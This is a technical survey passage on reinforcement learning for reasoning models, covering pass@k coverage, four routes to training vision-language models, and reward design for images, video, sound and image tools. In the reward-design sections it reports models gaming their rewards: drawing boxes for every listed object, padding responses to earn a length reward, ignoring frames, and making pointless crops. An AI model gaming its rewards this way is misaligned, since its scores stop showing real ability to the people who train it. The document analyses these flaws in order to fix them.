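| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

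The AIME changes are too small to support either side. Qwen's fall on AIME 2024 comes from two problems. In 1,024 attempts at each, the base model had solved one three times and the other once, about as often as random guessing would. Qwen's rise on AIME 2025 also comes from two problems, one of which the trained model solved 24 times and the other once.

BoxNet offers much stronger evidence that training adds new abilities, since both models solved many more problems and had to produce whole plans. In one problem, the plan must deliver three boxes and first move one of them to a neighbouring square. Gemma failed it in all 1,024 attempts before training and solved it in 749 afterwards. Some of its earlier plans were validly formatted but left boxes undelivered, so the format wasn't the obstacle. Going from a success rate under 0.3% to 73% gives Gemma's users an ability they didn't have before,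 even if the model could already have solved the problem given a million attempts.

Gemma's lower pass@1 on BoxNet is compatible with this. The model gained 1,011 correct responses on 14 newly solved problems but lost 2,819 on the 16 it could already solve, so it solved more problems at least once but gave fewer correct responses in total.

The clearest loss of ability after training is on CodeContests, a set of programming problems. One problem requires adding up the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The Qwen base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its successful programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and code together, the model failed every time because all its programs were too slow. The trained model did solve another problem 74 times that the base model never solved. Overall, out of 377 problems, it solved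 12 that the base model never had and failed 22 that the base model had solved, although its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

### Fewer strategies, and some that look new

To understand these changes, Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies the Qwen models used on 240 questions before and after training on mathematics, with 16 responses per question from each. A language model described the strategy in each response, then grouped the descriptions with no labels showing which model had produced each response. Differences in notation or arithmetic didn't count as different strategies, but an exhaustive search and an algebraic simplification did.

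The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, and it fell most on programming questions. For one question about the smallest difference between distant elements of a list, the base model used binary search in eight responses, nested loops in six and another method in two. The trained model used binary search in all 16 of its responses.

12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in any of the base model's 16 responses to that question. The base model may still have known these strategies, because 16 responses are a small sample. A strategy that it uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of such samples, so even a second batch from the base model would contain some strategies that the first lacked. In one of the study's own examples, the base model always compared every pair of positions, while the trained model switched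 to binary search in 11 of its 16 responses. The base model had already used binary search on the other question, so training seems to have taught it when to use the method.

Cheng and colleagues build a theory on this idea. In their model, the policy first picks a strategy $z$ from a fixed list and then carries it out. Training on problems $x_i$ changes the choice on a new problem $x'$ as follows:

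$$\pi_t(z\mid x')\propto\pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',x_i)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ and $\pi_t$ are the policies before and after training, and $c$ measures how much the new problem resembles each training problem to the model. Suppose the base model is equally likely to choose algebra or exhaustive search, and training on one problem raises the probability of algebra to 90% on that problem. On a new problem with a $c$ of 0.5, the probability of algebra rises from 50% to 75%. If only algebra works on the new problem, the model's chance of choosing the right strategy has risen by half. If only exhaustive search works, that chance has halved, although the model can still carry out the search as well as before.

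The theory shows that transfer, forgetting, and gains and losses in coverage can all happen without any new strategy. It can't show that new strategies never arise, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies.

### Which claims hold, and at how many attempts

The table shows results for the Qwen model trained on both mathematics and code. Each cell gives the base model's pass@k in percent, then the trained model's.

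| Attempts | AIME 2024 | CodeContests | BoxNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7 / 44.4 | 19.7 / 31.6 | 3.8 / 11.2 |
| 16 | 51.4 / 71.1 | 42.7 / 48.4 | 17.9 / 30.3 |
| 64 | 66.1 / 76.7 | 51.3 / 52.4 | 25.2 / 36.6 |
| 256 | 75.9 / 81.2 | 57.9 / 56.1 | 30.1 / 47.6 |
| 1,024 | 90.0 / 86.7 | 63.1 / 60.5 | 34.0 / 67.0 |

The trained model is usually the better choice for someone who takes one answer or a handful on tasks like those it trained on. Yue and colleagues' finding that training lowers coverage holds mainly in mathematics and programming with many attempts, but the number of attempts the base model needs to overtake the trained one varies. It needed dozens or hundreds in Cheng and colleagues' runs, which went through the data about twice. In the overtraining study's 20-epoch GRPO run, the base model was already ahead on MATH-500 at eight attempts.

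The BoxNet results contradict the stronger claim that reinforcement learning never extends what a model can solve within a realistic number of attempts. They also suggest looking for such gains on tasks that the base model rarely solves, that leave room for improvement and that a model can't pass by guessing. There is much less evidence that training creates strategies the base model lacked entirely. Sampling can't prove that a strategy was absent, and the examples so far look more like familiar methods applied to new problems.

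A developer who plans to generate hundreds of candidates and use a test suite to choose among them should therefore compare saved copies of the model at that number of attempts. An early copy, or even the base model, may solve more problems than the copy with the best pass@1.

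## Carrying the method to models that see: four routes

Developers began applying R1's method to images within weeks of its release. The update rule needs no changes, because a vision-language model (VLM) still writes its answer as text tokens that a verifier can score. The difficulties come from the image in the prompt and a shortage of suitable training data.

### How a VLM takes in a picture

A VLM consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes DeepSeek's current design. The encoder divides an image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers describing what is there. An image of 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, about the largest the model handles, has 96 squares on each side, or 9,216 in total. The model merges each three-by-three block of squares, which leaves 1,024 vectors. The projector, a small two-layer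 network, converts these into the format the language model uses for words, and they enter the prompt alongside the text tokens.

The first difference from text is that the model can misread the picture before it starts to reason. Suppose a model is asked for the difference between two bars on a chart, one at 40 and the other at 55. If it reads the taller bar as 50 and subtracts correctly, it answers 10 and gets no reward, so training penalises the correct subtraction along with the misreading. If a model reads such charts correctly 40% of the time and reasons correctly in 90% of those cases, it solves 36% of the problems. Perfect reasoning would raise this only to 40%, while perfect reading would raise it to 90%.

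If the encoder has lost a detail of the image, sampling more rollouts may not help, because all the rollouts for a question start from the same image vectors. They may then all fail, which leaves GRPO with nothing to reinforce.

Suitable problems are also harder to find. *Insight-V++* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that visual reasoning data costs more to collect than text and takes a lot of human work to annotate and check. *VLM-R1*, an early project on reinforcement learning for VLMs, observes that many visual tasks already come with correct answers. Both can be true, because researchers have long labelled images with the names, numbers and positions of objects, but few of these labels belong to problems that take many steps to solve.

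Finally, images rarely come with long reasoning. DeepSeek trained its encoder on about 47 billion images paired with alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. Such text may identify a chart, but it seldom shows someone misreading the chart, noticing the mistake and looking again. A VLM's pretraining data therefore probably contains fewer examples of visual checking than of mathematical checking, which gives reinforcement learning less to build on.

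### Reinforcement learning directly on a VLM

The simplest route is to apply reinforcement learning directly to an existing VLM. *R1-V* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this for less than $3, using GRPO to train Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model that had already been through SFT, to count objects in computer-generated scenes. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy on SuperCLEVR, another set of generated scenes, rose from 48.0% to 82.5%. In later comparisons that also covered geometry, *R1-V* found that reinforcement learning carried over better than SFT to unfamiliar kinds of problem, while SFT sometimes did better on familiar ones.

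R1-V improved even though its responses got shorter during training. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) suspected that the earlier SFT had caused the shortening. They trained the base version of the same model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and called the result VisualThinker-R1-Zero.

The training questions came from SAT, a synthetic dataset about the positions, depth and number of objects in a scene. A correct answer earned 1 point and the right format earned another. Training took 1,500 steps on four H100 chips, with eight rollouts per question and at most 700 tokens per response. Responses first got shorter, as the model stopped writing stray HTML code, and then grew longer as accuracy rose. The model also began to reconsider its answers, in one case writing "But wait! I can think of something else."

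The table gives accuracy in percent on CV-Bench, a test made from real photographs and standard vision datasets.

| Model | Overall | Counting | Spatial relation | Depth | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 31.4 | 54.7 | 22.5 | 0.2 | 31.7 |
| Base model + SFT | 57.8 | 60.0 | 68.9 | 55.0 | 45.8 |
| Base model + RL (VisualThinker) | 59.5 | 59.6 | 66.8 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| Instruct model | 55.6 | 45.4 | 68.9 | 58.7 | 51.7 |
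| Instruct model + RL | 66.0 | 69.5 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 65.5 |

The overall gain of 28 points is weak evidence of better reasoning. On the depth questions, the model has to pick the closer of two objects, so guessing would get half of them right. The base model scored 0.2%, which means it almost never gave a usable answer. After training, it did only slightly better than guessing on depth. It gained 5 points on counting, where the base model could already answer.

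The instruct model is the better test because it could answer from the start, and it gained about 10 points. It also finished ahead of VisualThinker, although its reasoning became short and empty. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, then answered "box" without doing so.

Zhou and colleagues tried to find out why these responses stayed short by freezing the image encoder in one run and the language model in another, so that training could change only the rest. Accuracy reached 68.3% with the encoder frozen and 65.4% with the language model frozen, but the responses stayed short both times. The 65.4% result is surprising because accuracy rose by almost 10 points even though the part of the model that writes the reasoning didn't change.

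They also tried rewarding longer responses with an extra 0.001 points per token. At that rate, a 700-token response gets 0.7 points for length alone, compared with 1 point for a correct answer. Accuracy barely changed, and the model wrote strings of trivial statements, such as that the giraffe is not above the person and the person is not below the giraffe, until it ran out of tokens.

The most likely explanation is that these questions don't need long reasoning. Deciding which object is closer depends mainly on seeing the picture accurately, and a model that already answers in one line gains nothing by writing more. GRPO's bias towards short correct responses also discourages longer ones. Growth in response length is therefore a poor test of whether the method has worked on images, particularly for tasks that are mostly perception.

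Direct reinforcement learning is attractive for such tasks because it needs only questions with checkable answers, and a small team can afford it. But, as in text, it can only strengthen what the VLM already does occasionally.

### A cold start on multimodal examples

If a VLM seldom reasons at length, developers can first train it on examples of long reasoning. These were hard to find in early 2025 because most reasoning models available then, including DeepSeek-R1, couldn't take images as input. *SFT or RL?* (2025) documents a workaround in which R1 receives a written description of the image and reasons as if it could see it. The prompt includes the instruction "Never mention that you are reading text or captions."

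This produces long reasoning cheaply, but R1 works only from the description. If the description leaves out the colour of a car, R1 can only guess or say that the image is unclear, and the student learns to do the same even when the picture clearly shows the colour. The project's search for signs of reflection in the results is also unreliable. The search matched strings such as "again" and "check" anywhere in the text, so it would also count "against" and "checkered".

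Vision-R1, published in March 2025, used the same workaround on a large scale. A VLM described the images and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned from the descriptions, which gave about 200,000 examples for fine-tuning a 7B Qwen VLM. Vision-R1 then trained the model with GRPO on about 10,000 mathematics problems with pictures, rewarding a response only if both its answer and its format were right.

The cold start taught Vision-R1 to write at length, but its correct answers came mostly from its shorter attempts, and it rambled when given a generous limit. The developers therefore set the limit at 4,000 tokens and doubled it once the model reasoned well within it. The finished model gained about 6 points on average across several visual mathematics benchmarks. Ring's developers later raised their limit in steps too, but their starting model had to learn to write more rather than less.

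OpenMMReasoner, from November 2025, put more effort into the data. It used 874,000 examples for the cold start and 74,000 for reinforcement learning, and improved on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct by 11.6% across nine benchmarks. That figure combines both stages, so it doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

Dong and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone has trouble producing complex visual reasoning, so they too start with SFT. They avoid human annotation by having one model write the reasoning step by step and others score it. In their system, one VLM reasons at length and a second judges the reasoning and gives the answer. They train both with a GRPO-style method, then use the second model's judgements to help select better reasoning for retraining the first. Applied to Qwen2.5-VL, the method improved results by 4.8% on general image-reasoning benchmarks and by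 6.9% on six video benchmarks. Part of the improvement may come from using two models, which also takes more compute per answer.

Using SFT before GRPO goes back at least to *Reason-RFT* (2025), whose developers worried that imitation alone would make a model rigid. The same order is still used for agents, as in *Video-DeepResearch* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos by combining what they see with outside searches. Its developers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct on 7,000 worked examples of this process. They added 7,000 text-only questions because the model used its text tools too little, then trained it with GRPO. The experiments ran on four machines with H800 chips.

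In that project, the cold start taught the model a procedure it would have been unlikely to discover by chance, which is the best reason to choose this route. When a VLM can already attempt a task, the examples have to be good enough to justify the work, because the student also learns the teacher's mistakes about what is in the picture.

### Moving reasoning over from text

Good reasoning examples are much easier to find in text, so another option is to teach reasoning with text and hope that the skill carries over to images. A developer can either attach an image encoder to a language model that already reasons or train an existing VLM on text alone.

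Skywork R1V, released in March 2025, took the first approach. Its language model was the 32B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The developers trained the projector with an ordinary model of the same architecture and then moved it to the reasoning model, so they did not yet need a large set of visual reasoning examples. They then applied rounds of SFT, followed by GRPO. The model scored 69.0% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. On AIME 2024 it scored 72.0%, almost the same as the 72.6% that DeepSeek reported for the language model alone, so adding vision reduced its mathematical ability very little.

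X-Reasoner, from May 2025, took the second approach. It trained a 7B Qwen VLM to imitate long text solutions, then used reinforcement learning on text problems with verifiable rewards. The model's scores on image benchmarks rose, although neither stage included images.

The strongest evidence for this kind of transfer comes from *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on a much larger model. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned the model only on text, a step it calls zero-vision SFT. The model learned to handle images by writing Python code, for example to crop a picture or to separate objects from the background and count them. In preliminary experiments, adding visual examples to this stage made the model much worse at visual tasks that involve tools. Moonshot suggests that its visual examples weren't good or varied enough, so the result doesn't show that visual examples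 are harmful in general.

Moonshot thinks the transfer worked because the model had already learned from text and images together in pretraining. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731-Vision*, a community project, skips that joint pretraining and connects the image encoder from Moonshot's later Kimi K3 to a frozen DeepSeek text model. The combination scores 54.6% on MMMU, compared with 84.3% for Kimi K2.5. The low score is no surprise, since its makers offer it as a starting point for further training, but it suggests that joining a strong image encoder to a strong text model isn't enough by itself.

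With more training, an added encoder can work well. DeepSeek released an experimental vision version of V4-Flash in 2026 and compared it with the text model. The vision version scored 63.6% on DSBench-Hard, up from 59.6%, and 25.7% on AutomationBench, up from 25.1%. Both are text benchmarks for agents, and neither showed any sign that adding vision had hurt the model. On ApexBench, where some tasks include images that the text model ignores, the score rose from 26.2% to 36.5%.

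Transfer from text suits developers who have a strong reasoning model and few visual problems to train on. It teaches the model how to work through a problem, but it can't correct a misread chart. Moonshot found that after zero-vision SFT, Kimi K2.5 sometimes ignored the image.

### Reinforcement learning on text and images together

Moonshot trained Kimi k1.5, its model from January 2025, on both text and visual problems from the start. The visual problems were of three kinds: real-world questions, such as science problems with diagrams; generated puzzles; and ordinary text turned into pictures. The last kind trains the model to give the same answer whether a question arrives as text or as a screenshot. Kimi k1.5 scored 74.9% on MathVista, a benchmark of mathematics with images.

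Kimi K2.5 applied the idea to a mixture-of-experts model with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot took a nearly finished text model, Kimi K2, and continued pretraining it on about 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and images. After zero-vision SFT, Moonshot used reinforcement learning on three groups of visual tasks: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science problems filtered to ensure that they required the picture. The filter discourages the model from ignoring images, since doing so will usually lead to a wrong answer.

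The rewards came mostly from rules that compare the answer with a reference. The update rule resembles Kimi k1.5's, but leaves out any token whose probability has moved too far from its value when the rollout was generated. During training, scores rose on all four benchmarks that Moonshot tracked, including by roughly 5 points on MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and by more than 10 on CharXiv (which tests the reading of scientific charts). Moonshot doesn't say how much compute this took, but reports that its software trains on mixed text and image data at 90% of the efficiency of text alone.

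Moonshot also tested the model on text before and after the visual stage.

| Text benchmark | Before visual RL (%) | After visual RL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 | 56.7 | 58.9 |

Moonshot concludes that visual training improves text performance, and suggests that practice in counting and extracting information from pictures reduces the model's uncertainty on similar text questions. The MMLU-Pro gain is unlikely to be chance, since that benchmark has about 12,000 questions. The other two gains are less certain. GPQA Diamond, for example, has 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers.

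However, the table compares the model only with its earlier version. The same amount of extra reinforcement learning on text might have raised these scores as much or more, so we can't credit the images without that comparison. The safer conclusion is that visual training did not harm performance on these three text tests. That is still useful to know, because training on mathematics alone easily damaged other skills in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

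After these results, Moonshot organised its later reinforcement learning by ability, such as reasoning, coding or knowledge, instead of by type of input, and mixed text and image problems within each ability. This is the most complete of the four routes, and the only one that trains perception and reasoning together while still training on text. It is also the hardest to copy, because it requires a model pretrained on both text and images and a large supply of problems of both kinds.

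### What large models do now

By late 2026, leading open developers had largely settled on adding images early. One reason is that early mixing scored higher in Moonshot's experiments, which kept the total number of text and image tokens fixed. Mixing in 10% images from the start of pretraining led to scores of 43.8 on visual reasoning and 58.5 on text reasoning, while adding 50% images for the last fifth led to 39.0 and 57.8.

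DeepSeek (2026) made the same change within a single product line. In September 2026, it retired the experimental vision version of V4-Flash and replaced it with V4.1-Flash, which was trained on images from the start of its 45-trillion-token pretraining. About one token in eight came from data that includes images. Text and image tokens tend to go to different experts, so the model balances the load on its experts separately for each type.

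The later training of V4.1-Flash follows the sequence DeepSeek used for V4: SFT, reinforcement learning, then on-policy distillation, this time from more than 40 teachers. The teachers cover different subjects and stages of development, and some have a different architecture from the student. DeepSeek says it introduced no new training algorithms and credits essentially all of the improvement to more and better tasks. The training lets the model build a web page, look at a screenshot of it and correct what looks wrong. DeepSeek reports that the model beats Kimi K3 on visual reasoning and professional charts but remains clearly behind the largest proprietary models.

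*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's July report, describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and built-in vision. According to published notes on *Kimi K3*, the model's training also moves from SFT to nine specialists trained by reinforcement learning, divided by subject and level of effort, and then to distillation from all nine. Two of the largest open developers thus use nearly the same procedure.

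Zhipu, another Chinese developer, also built its GLM vision models around reinforcement learning. *GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) describes pretraining on image–text pairs and academic documents that mix text with figures, to prepare the model for reinforcement learning across many kinds of task. Alibaba used its SAPO update rule to train the Qwen3-VL models.

These developers no longer have to choose a single route. Kimi K2.5, for example, learned its reasoning format from text, then was trained on images alone and finally on both together. A small team can't repeat the pretraining but can download the resulting model. Video-DeepResearch's developers built a second version of their agent on the newer Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, using the same cold start and GRPO.

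## Rewards for images, video, sound and image tools

All four routes need a way to score responses. The verifiers used for text can also score short answers. For other outputs, such as a box around an object or an edited picture, developers have to choose a measure of success, and the model can exploit most such measures.

### Overlap between boxes

A model locates an object by writing the coordinates of a rectangle around it. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and correct boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

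$$\text{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose both boxes are 10 by 10 and the predicted one is 5 units too far to the right. They share 50 of the 150 square units they cover, so the IoU is 0.33. An error of 3 units gives 0.54 and an error of 1 unit gives 0.82. Boxes that don't overlap score 0, so a prediction that narrowly misses the target gets the same reward as one far from it.

*VLM-R1* used IoU plus a format reward to train Qwen2.5-VL-3B to find the object a phrase describes. After 600 steps, the model's score on RefCOCO, which has the same kind of descriptions as the training data, had risen from 88.7 to 90.6, while SFT left it at 88.7. The difference was larger on LISA-Grounding, where the model has to work out which object a question refers to, such as the goalkeeper in a football match. Reinforcement learning raised that score from 56.5 to 63.1, while SFT lowered it to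 54.8.

A graded reward lets GRPO learn even when no box is perfect, but it can also magnify trivial differences. If four rollouts have an IoU of 0.92 and four have 0.90, the standard deviation is 0.01 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if four were right and four were wrong. The policy may then learn the habits of whoever drew the reference boxes.

### Finding every object

Detection is harder to score because the model has to find all the objects of a given kind. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-RFT*, had the model give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each box, and used the reward

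$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{IoU}_i+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}c'_i+R_{\text{format}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of boxes in the response. A box that matches a real object contributes its IoU and its confidence, $c'_i=c_i$. A box that matches nothing has an IoU of 0 and contributes $c'_i=1-c_i$, which rewards low confidence in a wrong box.

They trained Qwen2-VL-2B on a few labelled images per category. The classification columns show average accuracy on four sets of similar-looking flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. The reward for classification was 1 for the right name. The detection columns show mean average precision (mAP), a standard score that falls when a model misses objects or adds false ones. Before training, the model scored 56.0 on classification and 19.6 on detection.

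| Images per category | Classification, SFT | Classification, RL | Detection, SFT | Detection, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.7 | 80.3 | 19.5 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 55.6 | 81.9 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| 8 | 60.3 | 85.1 | 30.2 | 47.4 |
| 16 | 64.0 | 85.3 | 31.3 | 46.8 |

*Visual-RFT* highlights a gain of 24.3 points over the untrained model from training on one image per category. The gain over SFT is 28.6 points. Both figures probably overstate what the model learned about the categories. On the car dataset, which has 196 classes, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 93.8% after training on one photograph per class. One photograph can hardly teach a model to recognise a car from every angle, so the model probably knew most of the cars already and learned to use that knowledge. SFT was a weak baseline because training on the same photographs cut accuracy to 30.0%.

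The advantage over SFT was smaller for the stronger 7B model, which scored 54.3 on detection after reinforcement learning and 44.1 after SFT, with four images per category. The advantage also shrank when the researchers repeated a test on categories absent from training, using a new split of the data. *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a lead over SFT on that test of 11.2 points for the 2B model and 5.4 points for the 7B model, compared with 17.7 and 10.1 in the original paper.

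The formula has two weaknesses. It averages over only the boxes the model draws, so missing an object doesn't lower the reward. In a picture of three dogs, a response with one box at an IoU of 0.9 scores higher than one that finds all three at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The confidence term also encourages overconfidence. If a box has a 60% chance of matching, a calibrated confidence of 0.6 receives 0.52 on average, but a confidence of 1 receives 0.6. Neither problem prevented the gains in the table, and halving the weight of any of the three terms lowered the eight-image detection score.

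*VLM-R1* had the opposite problem. Its detection reward was originally the mAP, calculated with the standard scoring software for COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs. That software ignores any category that doesn't appear in the image being scored. The training prompts listed both present and absent objects, so boxes for the absent ones carried no penalty. The policy learned to draw boxes for everything on the list, and its responses became much longer.

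The developers fixed this by multiplying the mAP by a penalty for surplus boxes:

$$R=\min\!\left(1,\frac{L_{\text{true}}}{L_{\text{pred}}}\right)\times\text{mAP}$$

$L_{\text{true}}$ is the number of real objects and $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the number of boxes in the response. A response with 12 boxes for three objects keeps a quarter of its score. The table shows the effect on two detection tests.

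| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | COCO subset (mAP) | OVDEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.2 | 25.5 |
| SFT | 18.5 | 26.5 |
| RL with plain mAP reward | 11.8 | 21.7 |
| RL with penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 | 31.0 |

Training with the plain reward made the model worse than it was at the start, although the reward was the same kind of score as the test. Unlike the reward, the COCO test required the model to look for all 80 categories, and so counted the false boxes. With the penalty, the model began to reason about which objects were present before drawing any boxes.

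The training data mattered as much as the penalty. When the developers trained the model on COCO's one-word categories, it scored 12.6 on the COCO test. It reached the 21.1 after training on a dataset with full-sentence descriptions, some of which match nothing in the image. The developers credit the richer language, but the dataset's more complete labels may also have helped.

### Outlining an object

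Segmentation requires the exact outline of an object, which a language model can't easily write as text. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seg-Zero*, divided the work. A Qwen2.5-VL model reasons about the request and writes a box and two points inside the object. SAM 2, an existing segmentation model that stays frozen during training, turns these into an outline. The reward is the sum of five checks, each worth 1 or 0:

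- the reasoning is between the right markers;
- the answer has the required fields;
- the box has an IoU above 0.5 with the correct one;
- the box coordinates are within 10 pixels of the correct ones;
- the points are inside the box and within 100 pixels of the reference points.

The researchers used GRPO to train the 3B model on 9,000 examples with simple descriptions, then tested it on similar descriptions (RefCOCOg) and on requests that need reasoning (ReasonSeg), such as finding the food that gives lasting energy. The scores are the average IoU between the predicted and correct outlines, in percent.

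| Training | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 47.6 |
| SFT | 70.8 | 44.9 |
| RL, answer only | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| RL with reasoning | 73.6 | 53.8 |

Most of the gain came without any written reasoning, which added 2.5 points on ReasonSeg and almost nothing on RefCOCOg.

Using the raw IoU and distances as rewards instead of pass-or-fail checks lowered the RefCOCOg score to 70.2 and left ReasonSeg about the same, possibly because graded rewards magnify small, unimportant differences. The researchers inspected 100 RefCOCO annotations and found imprecise edges in almost 70, so a slightly higher IoU with the reference is often no improvement.

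None of the five checks measures the final outline. The points are the easiest part to exploit, because 100 pixels is a generous margin in an image 840 pixels wide and a point can pass without touching the object. They also contributed little, since the model scored 53.6 on ReasonSeg with the box alone. *SAM-R1* (2025) measures the outline by running the segmentation model during training and rewards its overlap with the correct outline. It scored 60.2 on ReasonSeg.

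*SAM-R1* also tried to reproduce the results of the 7B version of *Seg-Zero* and found that the published figures for different measures came from different checkpoints. The released model's main test score was 58.3, slightly above the reported 57.5. But on the validation set, it scored 52.0 instead of the reported 62.0 on a second measure that gives large objects more weight.

### Making a model use the order of events

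Many questions about videos, such as what sport people are playing, can be answered from a single frame, so a model can earn the full reward while ignoring time. Video-R1, released in March 2025, addresses this by having the policy generate two groups of responses to each question, one with the frames in order and one with them shuffled. If the group with ordered frames is more accurate, each correct response in it earns a bonus of 0.3. After SFT and this training, a 7B Qwen model scored about 36% on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, slightly above GPT-4o.

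The comparison is noisy when groups are small. Suppose the order makes no difference and the policy is right half the time. With eight rollouts per group, the ordered group will still come out ahead by chance 40% of the time.

The bonus may also have less effect than it seems, because GRPO rescales rewards so that 1.3 and 0 have the same effect as 1 and 0. On a question with a right-or-wrong answer, the bonus can only increase the weight of correctness relative to other rewards, such as those for format and length. It can't favour a correct response that used the order of events over one that guessed, since both receive it.

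Another shortcut appears when a model has to follow an object through several frames. Wu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RGBX-R1*, trained models to do this with ordinary images paired with infrared, depth or event-camera images. They noticed that models often continued a number pattern from the first box instead of looking at the pictures. This works for a while, because objects don't move far between early frames. The researchers therefore gave later frames more weight:

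$$R=\sum_{n}\log_{10}(\Delta t_n-\Delta t_{\min}+5)\times\text{IoU}_n$$

$\Delta t_n$ is the number of frames between the starting image and image $n$, and $\Delta t_{\min}$ is the smallest such gap. If the images are 26 frames apart, the first three time points have weights of 0.70, 1.49 and 1.76. The finished model beat SFT baselines by 22.7% across three kinds of camera, but it was also trained on more than 5,000 worked examples of reasoning, so the reward accounts for only part of the gain.

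### Sound and emotion

Multiple-choice audio questions need no new reward. In March 2025, researchers at Xiaomi applied GRPO to Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct with about 38,000 such questions. The model reached 64.5% on MMAU, a test covering speech, music and other sounds, on which human listeners score about 82%. It did better than versions trained with SFT. Asking the model to reason before answering brought no clear benefit, as with the simple spatial questions in the VisualThinker experiments. A model can earn this reward by guessing, or by choosing the most plausible option without using the sound. Replacing some recordings with silence would show how often the second approach works.

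R1-Omni, from Alibaba, uses pictures and sound to name the emotion of a person in a video. Its reward is 1 for the right label plus a format reward. After a cold start on 580 examples, reinforcement learning brought a 0.5-billion-parameter model to 65.8% on DFEW, a set of film clips, compared with 60.2% for SFT on the labels. On RAVDESS, a set of actors' recordings not used in training, reinforcement learning scored 43.0% and SFT 29.3%. But the developers found that the reasoning sometimes described things that weren't in the video and underused tone of voice.

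The reward can't correct this, because it depends only on the label. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EMO-R3*, argue that the problem is worse for emotion than for mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer. With only a few emotions to choose from, a model can describe an amusing scene, answer "fear" and still earn the full reward if the label happens to be fear.

Their method, for still images, makes the model reason in fixed steps and then checks the steps. The model first lists what in the picture might cause an emotion, then describes how a person would react. One check gives the model the picture and the first step and asks whether the text can describe the image. Another gives it the first two steps without the picture and asks which emotion fits them best. The total reward is

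$$R=(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)R_{\text{label}}+\lambda_1\frac{R_{\text{image}}+R_{\text{emotion}}}{2}+\lambda_2R_{\text{format}}$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weights. A response whose reasoning contradicts its answer now loses part of the reward. Vague text could still pass, though. "People outdoors" is a fair description of many pictures, and a second step that simply names the emotion makes the last check easy. The model is also judging its own work, so it may approve its own mistakes.

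### Paying a model to use image tools

Some models can crop or enlarge part of an image while they reason, which helps when the answer depends on a small detail. But a policy is unlikely to try a tool that has never raised its reward, so developers often add a reward for using one.

DeepEyes, released in May 2025, pays only when the answer is also right:

$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]\times R_{\text{tool}}$$

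The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is a bonus for using the tool at least once. A 7B Qwen model trained with this reward learned to zoom in without any examples of zooming. It scored 90.1% on V\*, a test of finding small objects in large photographs. The condition prevents the policy from earning the bonus with useless crops and a wrong answer, but a policy that can already answer correctly without cropping can still earn it by making one pointless crop.

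GRIT, from the same month, has the model write box coordinates into its reasoning to point to the evidence, but the model doesn't receive an enlarged view. The training needed as few as 20 questions with images and answers. GRIT rewards correct answers and validly written coordinates but doesn't compare the boxes with any reference, so a model can earn the format reward with boxes around irrelevant parts of the picture.

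*Visual-RFT++* tested how much such a reward matters. In one of its tasks, the model answers questions about images that have been rotated, darkened, blurred or otherwise damaged, and can write Python code to repair them first. The model received a reward of 1 for any block of code, whatever it did. The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which measure word overlap with the reference answer.

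| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| No training, no code | 32.1 |
| No training, prompted to use code | 37.8 |
| RL, no reward for code | 35.6 |
| RL, reward for any code | 50.7 |
| RL, reward for code that runs | 51.3 |
| RL, reward for code that resembles a reference program | 28.4 |

Without the reward for code, reinforcement learning achieved less than a prompt. The strictest reward did worst, probably because it penalized programs that repaired the image differently. Requiring the code to run made little difference, since at least 96% of the expected code steps already produced code that ran. The model mainly struggled to choose the right repair. It chose the right kind 95% of the time for dark images but only 68% of the time for upside-down ones.

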